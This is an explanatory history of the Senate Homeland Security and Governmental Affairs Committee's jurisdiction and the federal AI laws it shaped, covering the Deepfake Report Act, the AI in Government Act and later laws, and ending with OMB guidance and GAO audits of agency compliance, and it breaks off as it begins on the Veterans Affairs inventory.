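# The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and federal AI policy: history and jurisdiction

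## What the committee is and what it has authority over

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC) is a standing committee. It handles most Senate bills on how civilian federal agencies organize themselves, manage their staff, keep their records and buy what they need. It has also received most of the bills on those agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2025 it had fifteen members, eight Republicans and seven Democrats. The chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the agenda, and the ranking member leads the minority party's members.

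The committee's *History* traces it to the Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments, which the Senate established in 1921 and later replaced with Government Operations (1952) and Governmental Affairs (1977). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the 9/11 Commission urged Congress to reorganize its oversight of homeland security, as the Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445* (2004) recounts. On October 9, 2004, the Senate passed S.Res. 445, which gave Governmental Affairs most business concerning the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and renamed it the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The change took effect when the next Congress met in January 2005.

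### Three sources of jurisdiction

A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which the Senate sends it bills. This committee's authority comes from Senate Rule XXV(k), S. Res. 445, and the resolution that funds its work for each two-year Congress. The committee reprints all three in *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress*.

Rule XXV(k) lists twelve subjects. The ones that matter here are the organization of the executive branch, the federal civil service and the status of its employees, government information, and budget and accounting measures other than appropriations. Several others (the Postal Service, the municipal affairs of the District of Columbia, nuclear export policy) have little to do with AI. A bill to put a Chief AI Officer in every agency fits under the organization of the executive branch, and a bill to train federal managers in AI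 fits under the civil service. A requirement that agencies publish AI use case inventories, which list how they use or plan to use AI, seems closest to government information. These matches are partly guesswork, because the Senate gives no written reasons when it sends a bill to a committee.

S. Res. 445 repeats the list and adds DHS. In the floor debate, which the Congressional Record printed as *Intelligence Committee Reorganization* (2004), Senators Harry Reid and Mitch McConnell agreed that only the DHS paragraph was new and that the rest restated Governmental Affairs' existing jurisdiction. The committee's authority over how agencies manage AI therefore comes from this older jurisdiction, which predates September 11 and does not depend on DHS.

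The DHS paragraph has large holes in it. It leaves out:

- the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Secret Service and the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center;
- the citizenship and immigration service, and the immigration work of the border and customs agencies;
- customs revenue and trade functions;
- the National Flood Insurance Act and the related work of the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

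McConnell told the Senate that roughly 25 committees and subcommittees had claimed some part of homeland security, and several kept their parts. Charles Grassley, speaking for the Finance Committee, pointed to its 188 years of handling customs. These exceptions matter for AI. The paragraph clearly covers DHS headquarters policy on AI, but a bill about TSA's face-scanning at airports or about software for immigration enforcement would have to reach the committee some other way.

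The committee's AI laws consist largely of instructions to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the General Services Administration (GSA), but the subjects listed in the rule and in S. Res. 445 do not include AI, procurement or GSA. OMB appears once, in a clause on nominations. The committee shares review of nominees for OMB's director and deputy director for budget with the Budget Committee, and if one committee approves a nominee, the other has 30 days to act before it loses the chance.

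The explanation is fairly dull. Senate rules define jurisdiction by broad policy area and seldom by agency, as Oleszek (2021) explains in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*. Authority over an agency therefore follows from what the agency does, and four agencies come up constantly in the committee's AI work:

- OMB is the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, mostly by memorandum. A law telling it to write rules on AI is a law about how the executive branch runs.
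- GSA runs much of the government's common purchasing and many of its shared technology services.
- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets job categories and hiring rules for the civil service, a subject that the rule lists outright.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Its head is the Comptroller General, whose reports the committee has a standing duty to receive and examine.

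Procurement has the least support in the text, but the committee treats it as part of its jurisdiction. Its *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 117th Congress* assigned one subcommittee the review of federal contracting, including GSA's acquisition functions, and another the modernization of federal information technology. A plain-language list from the committee's website, which Ballotpedia reproduces in *United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs*, includes "government contracting". A committee can't expand its own jurisdiction by describing it broadly, so these lists are only evidence of how the committee interprets it. Practice carries more weight, because the Senate does send the committee procurement bills and past referrals guide later ones.

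### Where an AI bill goes

Under Rule XVII of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, a disputed bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over the subject that "predominates" in it. The presiding officer formally decides, and senators can appeal the decision. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, makes nearly all referrals. According to Oleszek, the predominant subject is usually the one the bill addresses at greatest length. Taxes are the exception, since even a small revenue provision sends a bill to Finance.

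On January 7, 2025, a bill on teleworking federal employees went to this committee, and a bill requiring disclosure of cameras in internet-connected devices went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Congressional Record, 2025). The first regulated agencies and the second regulated products, and AI bills divide in much the same way. A senator who wants an AI bill to come before this committee can therefore write it mainly about agencies. Two early AI bills fell under the two halves of the committee's remit, the Deepfake Report Act under DHS and the AI in Government Act under agency management.

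Commerce has the largest share of the rest, including technical standards and most proposals aimed at private developers. In July 2024 it approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced models. The Commerce Committee's announcement, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, also covered research testbeds and prize competitions. Armed Services handles military AI. Judiciary handles criminal law, copyright and much of civil liberties. It shares the subject of government information with Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, an overlap that senators deliberately preserved in 2004.

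The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 445* (2004) revised a special arrangement for referring bills that concern intelligence agencies. If this committee approves a bill that touches the Intelligence Committee's subjects, the chair of Intelligence can have the bill referred there for ten days. This committee's chair can do the same when an Intelligence Committee bill touches this committee's subjects. Other bills are rarely referred to two committees, and doing so usually requires the consent of the whole Senate.

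The committee cannot easily add rules for AI companies to a bill about agencies, because any senator can object on the floor to a committee amendment that contains significant matter outside the committee's jurisdiction. The committee can avoid that objection by writing a new bill, but Oleszek notes that such a bill would probably sit on the calendar until the other committees were satisfied. Federal purchasing offers a less direct way to influence private developers. At a hearing in September 2023, then-chair Gary Peters argued that the terms the government sets as a buyer could shape practice across the industry.

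### The wider power to investigate

The third source of authority, the funding resolution, greatly broadens the committee's reach. The current resolution, S. Res. 94, which the Senate adopted on February 27, 2025, runs through February 28, 2027 and allows the committee about $14.4 million for fiscal year 2026. It also authorizes investigations into the efficiency of every branch of government, improper dealings between officials and contractors, organized crime, and a catch-all category of crime affecting national welfare that includes computer fraud. These investigations may extend to the records and activities of "any persons, corporation, or other entity".

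The committee can back its investigations with subpoenas. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025), the chair can subpoena testimony or documents after giving the ranking member 72 hours' notice, not counting weekends, or without waiting if the chair certifies in writing that the matter is urgent. The ranking member cannot veto the subpoena, so the choice of chair matters even more for investigations than for bills.

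The Secret Service is the clearest example of the difference between the two powers. S. Res. 445 expressly excludes the agency from the committee's DHS jurisdiction. Yet after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, the committee led an inquiry into the agency's failures, with 12 transcribed interviews and more than 2,800 pages of documents, according to its *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025).

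The committee can study uses of AI even when another committee would ordinarily handle the legislation. In June 2024, its majority staff published a report on how hedge funds use AI in trading, which found that regulators were not keeping up with the technology and that the funds lacked baseline standards. The committee could recommend reforms, but because hedge funds are not federal agencies, a bill to regulate them would ordinarily go to the Banking Committee. The same power to study problems also supports hearings, including one on AI agents in September 2026.

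### From referral to law

After referral, a bill waits for the chair to put it on the committee's agenda, and most bills never get there. The committee holds its regular meeting on the first Wednesday of each month when Congress is in session. If the chair refuses to call a special meeting, a majority of members can force one, though that usually requires some members of the chair's own party to defy the chair openly.

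The committee can send a bill to the full Senate only if a majority of its members are physically present and most of those present vote yes. On a committee of fifteen, at least eight senators must be in the room, and as few as five can approve the bill. Absent members can record a position by proxy, but it doesn't count in the tally. Once the committee sends an approved bill to the Senate, it is called a reported bill, and it often comes with a written report explaining it. The committee's rules call for the report to estimate the bill's costs and regulatory effects, including effects on privacy and paperwork, or to explain why the committee could not. Members who disagree can add their own views. These reports are often the best evidence of what a law's sponsors meant.

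The bill then goes on the Senate's calendar, where it competes with other bills for very little floor time. Most committee bills that pass do so by unanimous consent, with no recorded vote, but a single senator can block this by objecting. The alternative is floor debate, which Senate leaders rarely schedule for a bill about agency management. A few bills skip committee under Rule XIV, which lets a senator place a measure directly on the calendar, although Oleszek adds that such a bill would still probably need the relevant committee's support to advance.

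The other way to pass a bill is to add its text to one that Congress is going to pass anyway, such as a government funding package or the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. This avoids separate floor time, but the Armed Services committees write the NDAA, so the sponsors of a civilian AI bill have to bargain with people who have other priorities. Any bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress expires, and its sponsors must start again.

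By its own account, the committee sent 186 bills and 68 post office namings to the Senate floor in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), of which 96 became standalone laws. Some of the others were enacted as part of larger packages, so counting only standalone laws understates what the committee accomplished.

### Chairs and ranking members since 2019

Four senators have held the two leading posts in this period, and Peters has held one or the other throughout. Each party's membership takes effect when the Senate adopts a resolution for it, which can be some weeks into a new Congress. The 2019 resolutions include the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 13* (2019), for the Democratic minority. In 2021 the Senate was split fifty to fifty, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate (Finally) Organizes, Names Committee Assignments for 117th Congress* explains that the parties could not begin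 serious bargaining until after the Georgia runoffs of January 5. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 28* (2021) made Peters chair on February 3, and the committee had seven members from each party. The 2023 resolutions, including the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 30*, were adopted on February 2.

| Congress | Senate named members | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
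| 116th (2019–2020) | January 9, 2019 | Ron Johnson (R-Wisconsin) | Gary Peters (D-Michigan) |
| 117th (2021–2022) | February 3, 2021 | Gary Peters (D-Michigan) | Rob Portman (R-Ohio) |
| 118th (2023–2024) | February 2, 2023 | Gary Peters (D-Michigan) | Rand Paul (R-Kentucky) |
| 119th (2025 to December 2026) | January 7, 2025 | Rand Paul (R-Kentucky) | Gary Peters (D-Michigan) |

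## The Deepfake Report Act and the AI in Government Act, 2019–2020

Between July and November 2019 the committee, with Ron Johnson as chair and Gary Peters as ranking member, approved two bills on AI. Johnson brought both to a vote but sponsored neither. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican who became ranking member in 2021, was more active. He co-chaired the Senate AI Caucus and contributed to the amendments that rewrote both bills.

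### Reports on deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, recording or image made or altered with AI to show something that never happened. Portman introduced the Deepfake Report Act (S. 2065) on July 9, 2019, with three Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, Peters among them. The committee approved it fifteen days later.

The bill uses the term "digital content forgery", which it defines as the use of emerging technologies, including AI, to "fabricate or manipulate audio, visual, or text content with the intent to mislead". Because the definition covers text, it includes a forged letter written by a language model as well as a fake video. It also requires intent to mislead, so it excludes a parody that nobody is supposed to believe. It arguably excludes a misleading clip made with ordinary editing software too, because such software is not an emerging technology.

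The bill required DHS, through its Under Secretary for Science and Technology, to report within a year of enactment and annually for five years after that. The text is in the Congressional Record's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). Each report had to cover:

- the technologies behind forgeries, and the types of forgery, including those that serve fraud or violate civil rights;
- how foreign governments, and private groups in the United States, use forgeries or could use them;
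- the benefits and dangers of deep learning that generates realistic but false events;
- ways to detect forgeries, warn people about them and counter them.

DHS could hold public hearings. It had to write the reports in unclassified form, but could add a classified annex. The bill banned nothing and gave DHS no power over the people who make deepfakes or the websites that carry them.

At the committee's meeting, Portman offered a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text. The committee's report, *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019), lists an end date for the reports, a narrower focus on fraud, harm and civil rights violations, and clarifications about public records and paperwork laws. Portman's original text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site BillSponsor, required DHS to recommend whether the government needed new legal powers against deepfakes and to consult the intelligence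 agencies, the Secretary of Defense, the Justice Department's computer crime section and others. In two larger changes, the substitute dropped the recommendation and made consultation optional. The schedule seems to have changed too, since the companion House bill (2019) called for a first report within 200 days and another every 18 months, with no end date.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 24, 2019, together with other business. All fourteen members except Kamala Harris were present. Peters called the approval unanimous in the committee's *Peters, Portman Bill Responding to Growing Threat of Deepfakes Advances in Senate*, although a voice vote does not record how each member voted. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 from 2019 to 2024.

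The committee's report on the bill cites no hearing of its own and relies on one that the House Intelligence Committee held in June 2019. Clint Watts, a researcher, predicted at that hearing that China and Russia would use deepfakes to discredit dissidents and distort Americans' view of reality, and that fakes could set off violence. For the violence, he cited false rumors on WhatsApp in India, and the report's main evidence on Russia concerns advertisements and automated social media accounts around the 2016 and 2018 elections. Neither example depended on deepfakes, which the report partly acknowledges by noting that Russia had managed "even without this powerful technology". The evidence justified asking for a study but would have been weak support for a ban. The report also mentions stronger measures that experts had suggested, such as forbidding public figures to spread deepfakes and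 encouraging social media companies to adopt digital signatures. The bill contained none of them, and most would probably have fallen under other committees' jurisdiction.

On October 24, 2019, the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and without debate, at the request of Rick Scott of Florida. The bill then went to the House and expired there at the end of 2020, according to BillTrack50's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019).

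### Section 9004 and what DHS published

Congress enacted a revised version of the Deepfake Report Act as section 9004 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2021, rather than as a standalone law. President Trump vetoed the NDAA on December 23, 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the final wording, most of which matches the Senate bill. Congress expanded the required reports to cover forgeries that harass, coerce or silence vulnerable people, and to examine how forgeries spread as well as how people make them. It also restored a little of the mandatory consultation that Portman had removed by requiring DHS to consult the Director of National Intelligence on detection and countermeasures.

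A contributor to The Hill wrote that winter that the deepfake provisions then before the president could lay the groundwork for federal regulation. The DHS reports were less likely to do so than some of the others. Section 9004 calls for recommendations on identifying suspect content and warning users about it, but it does not restore the question about new legal powers. Congress also assigned deepfake work to other agencies. ASIS International's *U.S. Laws Address Deepfakes* lists a Defense Department study of fakes depicting service members and a separate law, signed in late December, that assigned deepfake research to the National Science Foundation. It describes section 9004 as largely an expansion of a report that the previous year's NDAA had required.

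The first DHS report was due by January 1, 2022. CBO had counted five reports, but the wording (one within a year, then annually for five years) can also be read as requiring six, with the last due on January 1, 2027.

DHS publicly released at least one report on the subject, the 99-page *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*, in January 2025. Edwards (2025), in *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*, writes that the report covers the technologies that create and spread forgeries, their possible use by foreign governments and nongovernmental organizations, and ways to reduce the risk. These subjects match section 9004 closely enough that DHS probably wrote the report to meet the requirement, though Edwards does not mention the law. The report discusses detecting forgeries by training people and using automated tools that analyze the context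 of a suspect item. It also calls for other methods to stop deepfakes from spreading. Some of its eight headings cover subjects well beyond forgeries, including AI hardware and milestones toward artificial general intelligence.

The release came just after the fourth annual deadline. DHS may have met the other deadlines without publishing its reports, because section 9004 requires it only to submit them to Congress. But because only one report was made public, the law did less to raise public awareness than Peters had promised in 2019.

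### The AI in Government Act

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the AI in Government Act (S. 1363) on May 8, 2019, with Portman, Harris and Cory Gardner of Colorado. Peters joined them later. Schatz was the senior Democrat on a Commerce subcommittee that dealt with technology. He did not sit on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, but the Senate sent his bill there because it was about how agencies run.

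As the committee approved it, the bill had three parts:

- **A center at GSA.** The AI Center of Excellence would bring together experts from inside and outside government, publish information about agencies' AI projects, help agencies buy and use AI, and advise the White House on policy.
- **A memorandum from OMB.** Within 270 days OMB had to tell agencies how to develop policies for buying and using AI, how to remove barriers to its use, and how to find and reduce bias. It had to publish a draft for comment first, within 180 days. Each agency that used AI or expected to would then have 180 days from the final memorandum to post a plan for following it.
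- **A job series from OPM.** OPM had to identify the skills that AI work requires and create or update an occupational series, the civil service's term for a job category. It also had to count the AI employees at each agency and forecast how many each would need in three and ten years.

Portman and Peters had reshaped the bill with a joint substitute. The U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020) prints the old and new texts together. Schatz's version had an advisory board with seats for industry, universities and civil liberties groups. It required the center to study legal and ethical problems, including effects on privacy and civil rights, and required agencies to take public comments on their plans. The substitute removed all of this, but it let the public comment on OMB's draft, added the workforce count and forecasts, and expanded the center's work on procurement. It also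 extended the center's life from five years to ten and required GSA to brief the committee every year. On balance, the substitute shifted the center's focus away from studying AI's risks and toward helping agencies adopt it.

Official descriptions of the bill did not always reflect these changes. The committee's report on the bill, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), lists a requirement that GSA keep an online repository of all the agency plans, which was in Schatz's original but not in the text the committee approved. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use Of Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the bill's impending enactment in December 2020, still mentions the advisory board. Committee reports are useful evidence of what sponsors wanted, but the text is a safer guide to this bill's provisions.

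The committee approved the bill by voice vote on November 6, 2019, with the same thirteen senators present as in July. Harris, a cosponsor, was again the only member absent. CBO estimated that the bill would cost about $2 million a year, mainly for four or five new employees and a website that would cost about $1 million to run.

The committee's report quotes a 2017 estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that automating routine tasks could free up to 1.2 billion hours of federal employees' time and save up to $41.1 billion annually. Both figures are upper bounds, and the bill had no provision for testing them. The report again relies on outside evidence for the risks of bias and opaque decisions, citing a 2017 hearing held by a Commerce subcommittee.

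### A center that came before its law

GSA created its AI Center of Excellence in October 2019, a month before the committee's vote. The center was added to GSA's Centers of Excellence program, which has run since October 2017 and whose teams help agencies modernize their technology, according to GSA's *Centers of Excellence*. In September 2019, GSA (2019) had announced a joint project between that program and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The committee's report says GSA created the AI center "in response to this legislation". That may be partly true, but GSA already had a program to house the center, and the White House was pushing AI.

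The bill's section on the center would therefore mostly have written an existing office into law. That would still have mattered, because GSA could no longer have closed the office on its own while the law was in force.

### From the committee's text to the enacted text

The version that became law came from the House. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, had introduced a companion bill, H.R. 2575, and the House passed an amended version on September 14, 2020. In the debate, published in the Congressional Record as *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, argued that Trump's 2019 executive order on AI promoted research and training but set no policies governing agencies' use of AI, and that the bill would fill the gap.

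Congress then put the House text into the year-end government funding law, which took effect on December 27, 2020. The enacted wording, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code section *Responsibility of Director*, differs from the committee's version in several ways.

| Provision | Committee's text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the GSA center | 10 years | 5 years, to December 27, 2025 |
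| Staff of the center | May hire temporary employees | Must use existing GSA staff and loans from other agencies where practicable |
| Yearly briefing on the center | Required | Omitted |
| OMB memorandum | Within 270 days, with updates every 2 years for 10 years | Same schedule; must also cover officials' responsibilities and include a template for agency plans |
| Agency plans | From agencies that use AI or expect to, after the first memorandum | From every agency, after the memorandum and each update, unless it states in writing that it has no AI and expects none |
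| OPM job series and forecasts | Within 1 year; forecasts for 3 and 10 years | Within 18 months; forecasts for 2 and 5 years |

The House weakened the center but strengthened the requirements for agency plans. Under the committee's text, an agency that posted nothing might have had no AI to report. The enacted text requires even agencies without AI to say that they have none, so posting nothing is a violation. Agencies must also revise their plans to reflect OMB's updates.

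The committee's text directed OMB to promote AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy, civil rights, and economic and national security. The enacted law omits only privacy from that list, though McNerney told the House that agencies' plans would have to address it. OMB could still cover privacy as part of civil liberties, or as an unintended consequence of AI, but the statute doesn't specifically require it to.

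### Whether the center's authority has lapsed

The section creating the center expired on December 27, 2025, and there is no sign that Congress extended it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had noted that September that the section was due to expire.

The 2025 expiration has limited practical effect because a separate statute authorizes the wider Centers of Excellence program until December 3, 2027. That statute, which became law on December 3, 2020, a few weeks before the AI in Government Act, names AI as one of the areas in which GSA may help agencies at their request and expense. The expired duties were specific to AI, such as publishing information about other agencies' projects and advising OMB on policy. GSA may be able to continue some of this work voluntarily, but the act no longer requires it.

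GSA's work on AI has continued. Four days after the sunset, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) described the agency as going "full speed ahead". The agency also runs USAi, an AI platform for federal employees, and has announced a partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop better ways to test AI systems before agencies use them. It is less clear whether the center survives as a distinct unit. GSA's web page *SI governance*, updated in October 2026, lists a chief officer, a board and an oversight committee but no center. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the agency used to say "AI". The omission is only weak evidence that the center is gone, since the page covers GSA's own use of the technology and the site's menu still links to the Centers of Excellence.

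OMB's duties last much longer than the center's. The schedule for updates starts from the date of OMB's memorandum. OMB issued it years late, in March 2024, when most of the center's five years had passed. GAO puts the next update at April 3, 2027, and the last at April 3, 2037. By then, the center that Congress created to advise OMB on this policy will have had no statutory mandate for more than eleven years.

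### Information and duties

The deepfake law requires DHS to report to Congress on a threat that comes mainly from outside the government, and it falls under the committee's homeland security jurisdiction. The law does not require anyone to act on the report. The AI in Government Act draws on the committee's older authority over agency management and assigns duties for the government's own use of AI. OMB must write policy, agencies must publicly post their plans for following it, and OPM must plan for staffing. Anyone can check an agency's website to see whether it has met the legal requirement to post a plan.

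## Two laws of 2022 and how agencies carried out the AI statutes

The AI in Government Act had been law for five weeks when Gary Peters became chair in February 2021, with Rob Portman as ranking member. The two senators had already rewritten the act's committee text together, and over the next two years they wrote two more AI laws. The AI Training Act provides training on how AI works for federal employees who buy and manage it. The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses and OMB to set terms for AI contracts. The partnership ended when Portman left the Senate in January 2023, eleven days after the Advancing American AI Act became law.

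### Training the people who buy AI

Peters introduced the AI Training Act (S. 2551) with Portman on July 29, 2021, and the committee approved it by voice vote six days later. Of the fourteen members, only Rand Paul was absent.

The committee's report, *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2021), takes its main argument from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had created. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that agencies that relied on contractors for all their digital expertise would lose the ability to make sound purchases on their own. The committee added that nobody had made a concerted effort to train the civilian workforce. GSA ran an informal community for employees interested in AI, but the committee did not consider it a substitute for a structured program.

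The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022) covers contracting officers as well as employees who manage programs, develop or test systems, run logistics or estimate costs. Agency heads can add anyone else. The law excludes the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration.

OMB, in coordination with GSA, must provide the training at least once a year and update it at least every two years. The course must explain the science behind AI, its benefits to the government, its risks (including discrimination and threats to privacy), ways to reduce those risks, and future trends. The law expires on October 17, 2032.

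The law requires OMB to offer the course but does not require any employee to take it. OMB must also measure participation and collect feedback, but neither would show whether agencies then bought better systems. CBO expected the program to need only five employees and to cost $9 million through 2026.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on December 17, 2021, with a substitute text from Peters, according to the Congressional Record. The House approved it 393 to 29 in September 2022, according to FastDemocracy, and President Biden signed it on October 17. In the committee's announcement, *Peters and Portman Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding*, Peters talked about Americans' safety and freedoms, while Portman wanted procurement staff who could tell which AI systems were useful to the government.

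### The Advancing American AI Act

Peters introduced this bill (S. 1353) on April 22, 2021, and the committee approved an amended version on May 12. LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* shows that the committee did not file its written report, S. Rept. 117-270, until December 19, 2022. By then both chambers had passed the NDAA for fiscal year 2023 with a version of the bill inside it, so the report came too late to inform anyone's vote. Biden signed the NDAA on December 23, which made that version law, although LegiScan lists S. 1353 itself as having died in the Senate.

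The bill became more specific before it was enacted. Bill Sponsor's *Advancing American AI Act* summarizes a version under which OMB would have told agencies how to make information about their AI public. The enacted text, *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), directs OMB to require the head of each agency to keep an inventory of its AI use cases, including planned ones, share it with other agencies, and make it public as far as is practicable and lawful. OMB is only "encouraged" to set up a central public directory.

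The rules for contracts appear under the heading "artificial intelligence hygiene". OMB must develop a way to ensure that AI contracts follow its guidance and protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Contracts must also specify who owns the data that a contractor handles for the government, and include considerations for protecting training data and algorithms from tampering. This part of the law largely overlaps with a separate bill by Peters and Portman on information held by AI contractors, such as face scans.

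DHS also had to issue policies on buying and using AI that gave "full consideration" to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and to security against misuse. Its privacy and civil rights officers had to take part and tell Congress what extra staff or money they needed. The department's inspector general had to work out what training auditors would need to examine AI systems.

OMB also had to choose four new uses of AI that combine data from separate systems, and have agencies test them with commercially available technology. The original bill had called for at least five. The law's examples include predicting demand for medical supplies and detecting fraud. Agencies had to assess the risks of each pilot and use privacy-preserving techniques where feasible. Another section, which had little to do with AI, raised the contract ceiling from $10 million to $25 million in an existing program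 for buying innovative commercial products.

None of this applies to the intelligence agencies, the inventory requirement does not apply to the Defense Department, and much of the rest is temporary.

| Requirement | First deadline | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| OMB provides AI training | October 17, 2023 | October 17, 2032 |
| OMB requires inventories | February 21, 2023 | December 2027 or February 2028, depending on when the five years start |
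| DHS issues AI policies | June 21, 2023 | No expiration date |
| OMB develops controls on AI contracts | December 23, 2023 | December 23, 2027 |
| OMB starts four pilots | December 23, 2023 | December 23, 2027 |

The inventories began with Executive Order 13960, FedScoop recounts, which Trump issued in December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term. The law made them harder for a later president to abolish and extended them to independent regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, was exempt from the order but is an agency under the law.

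### OMB's memoranda

OMB's guidance under the AI in Government Act was due on September 23, 2021, and was fifteen months late when the Advancing American AI Act passed. In that second act, Congress gave OMB more to consider when writing the guidance, including the National Security Commission's recommendations and advice from civil liberties experts, academics and industry.

OMB director Shalanda Young issued the guidance as memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, two and a half years late. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) cites the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act, and Executive Order 14110, which Biden had issued five months earlier. The order probably did more than the statutes did to get the memorandum written. OMB had missed the statutory deadline for a draft by more than two years, but it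 published one two days after Biden signed the order.

M-24-10 gave each agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for its use of AI. That requirement came from Biden's order, not from either statute. Agencies had 180 days to post the plans that the AI in Government Act requires. They also had to follow minimum safety practices when using AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and identify those uses in their inventories. Because the statutes define "agency" more broadly than the executive orders do, the memorandum also covered independent regulators.

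The contract controls were due in December 2023. OMB's first memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, followed in September 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and ordered OMB to revise both M-24-18 and the earlier M-24-10. That April, OMB replaced M-24-10, then about a year old, with M-25-21, and M-24-18 with M-25-22. In the White House's announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

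*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued as memorandum M-25-21, opens with Trump's Executive Order 14179. GAO calculates the due date of the next update required by the AI in Government Act from this memorandum, so it evidently treats M-25-21 as guidance under that law. In its purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB tells agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor and cites the Advancing American AI Act alongside the new order.

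M-25-21 changed the tone of OMB's guidance more than its requirements. Agencies still need a Chief AI Officer, an inventory and minimum practices for risky uses, though a single category, "high-impact" AI, replaced the separate ones for rights and safety. The memo also requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI. As under M-24-10, large agencies had to write an AI strategy, this time by the end of September 2025. The statutes may explain some of this continuity, since OMB could not simply drop the inventories or the agency plans, but they do not explain why OMB kept the requirement for Chief AI Officers.

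OMB has since issued instructions for the 2025 inventories. On December 11, 2025, it also issued memorandum M-26-04, three weeks after the November 20 deadline. The memorandum gives guidance on a July 2025 executive order that requires the AI models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The guidance was required by that order, not by the committee's laws.

### Missed deadlines and faulty inventories

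In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, which examined the AI in Government Act and two executive orders. Using public evidence, they could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, so the true figure could have been higher.

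GAO could ask the agencies directly, and its results were still poor. In an audit published in December 2023, GAO found that ten of 23 large civilian agencies had met all of the requirements that applied to them. Twelve had met some, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt. Twenty agencies had submitted inventories, and 15 of those were incomplete or inaccurate:

- Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as who was responsible for a use or whether the public could see it.
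- Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research projects, which the instructions had told them to exclude.
- The State Department listed 15 uses that it later decided were not AI.
- Four agencies listed some uses twice.

Agencies blamed staff errors and differing readings of the instructions. GAO was examining inventories that agencies had prepared under the executive order, before the Advancing American AI Act became law, so these faults did not violate that act. They do show how agencies had handled the inventory requirement that Congress was writing into statute.

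OPM also fell behind on the AI in Government Act. It sent Congress its plan for the required AI job category in December 2021, about eight months late, though GAO counted the requirement as met. OPM officials told GAO that a single category made little sense because AI work is spread across many occupations. The objection is reasonable, but the law also allowed OPM to update an existing category, and it had not done that either. According to GAO, by May 2024 OPM had produced the required staffing estimates and forecasts but still no category. OMB had not given agencies the template the law requires for their plans.

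GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. It reported that the agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, and all four seem to have concerned executive orders. The recommendations about OMB's template and OPM's job category apparently remained open. OMB officials declined to meet with GAO for that review.

Agencies did much better with Biden's 2023 order. In a separate review, GAO found that by June 2024 they had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it selected. The two reviews aren't fully comparable, because GAO chose different kinds of tasks for each. But OMB and OPM answer to the president, and the White House was pressing for results. The committee could ask for briefings, hold hearings and request audits, but these had not got the memorandum out on time.

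### From the statute to Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) inventory for 2025 shows how much of the system depends on OMB. The Advancing American AI Act requires the department to keep an inventory and publish it where possible, but does not specify what an entry should contain or mention risk ratings.

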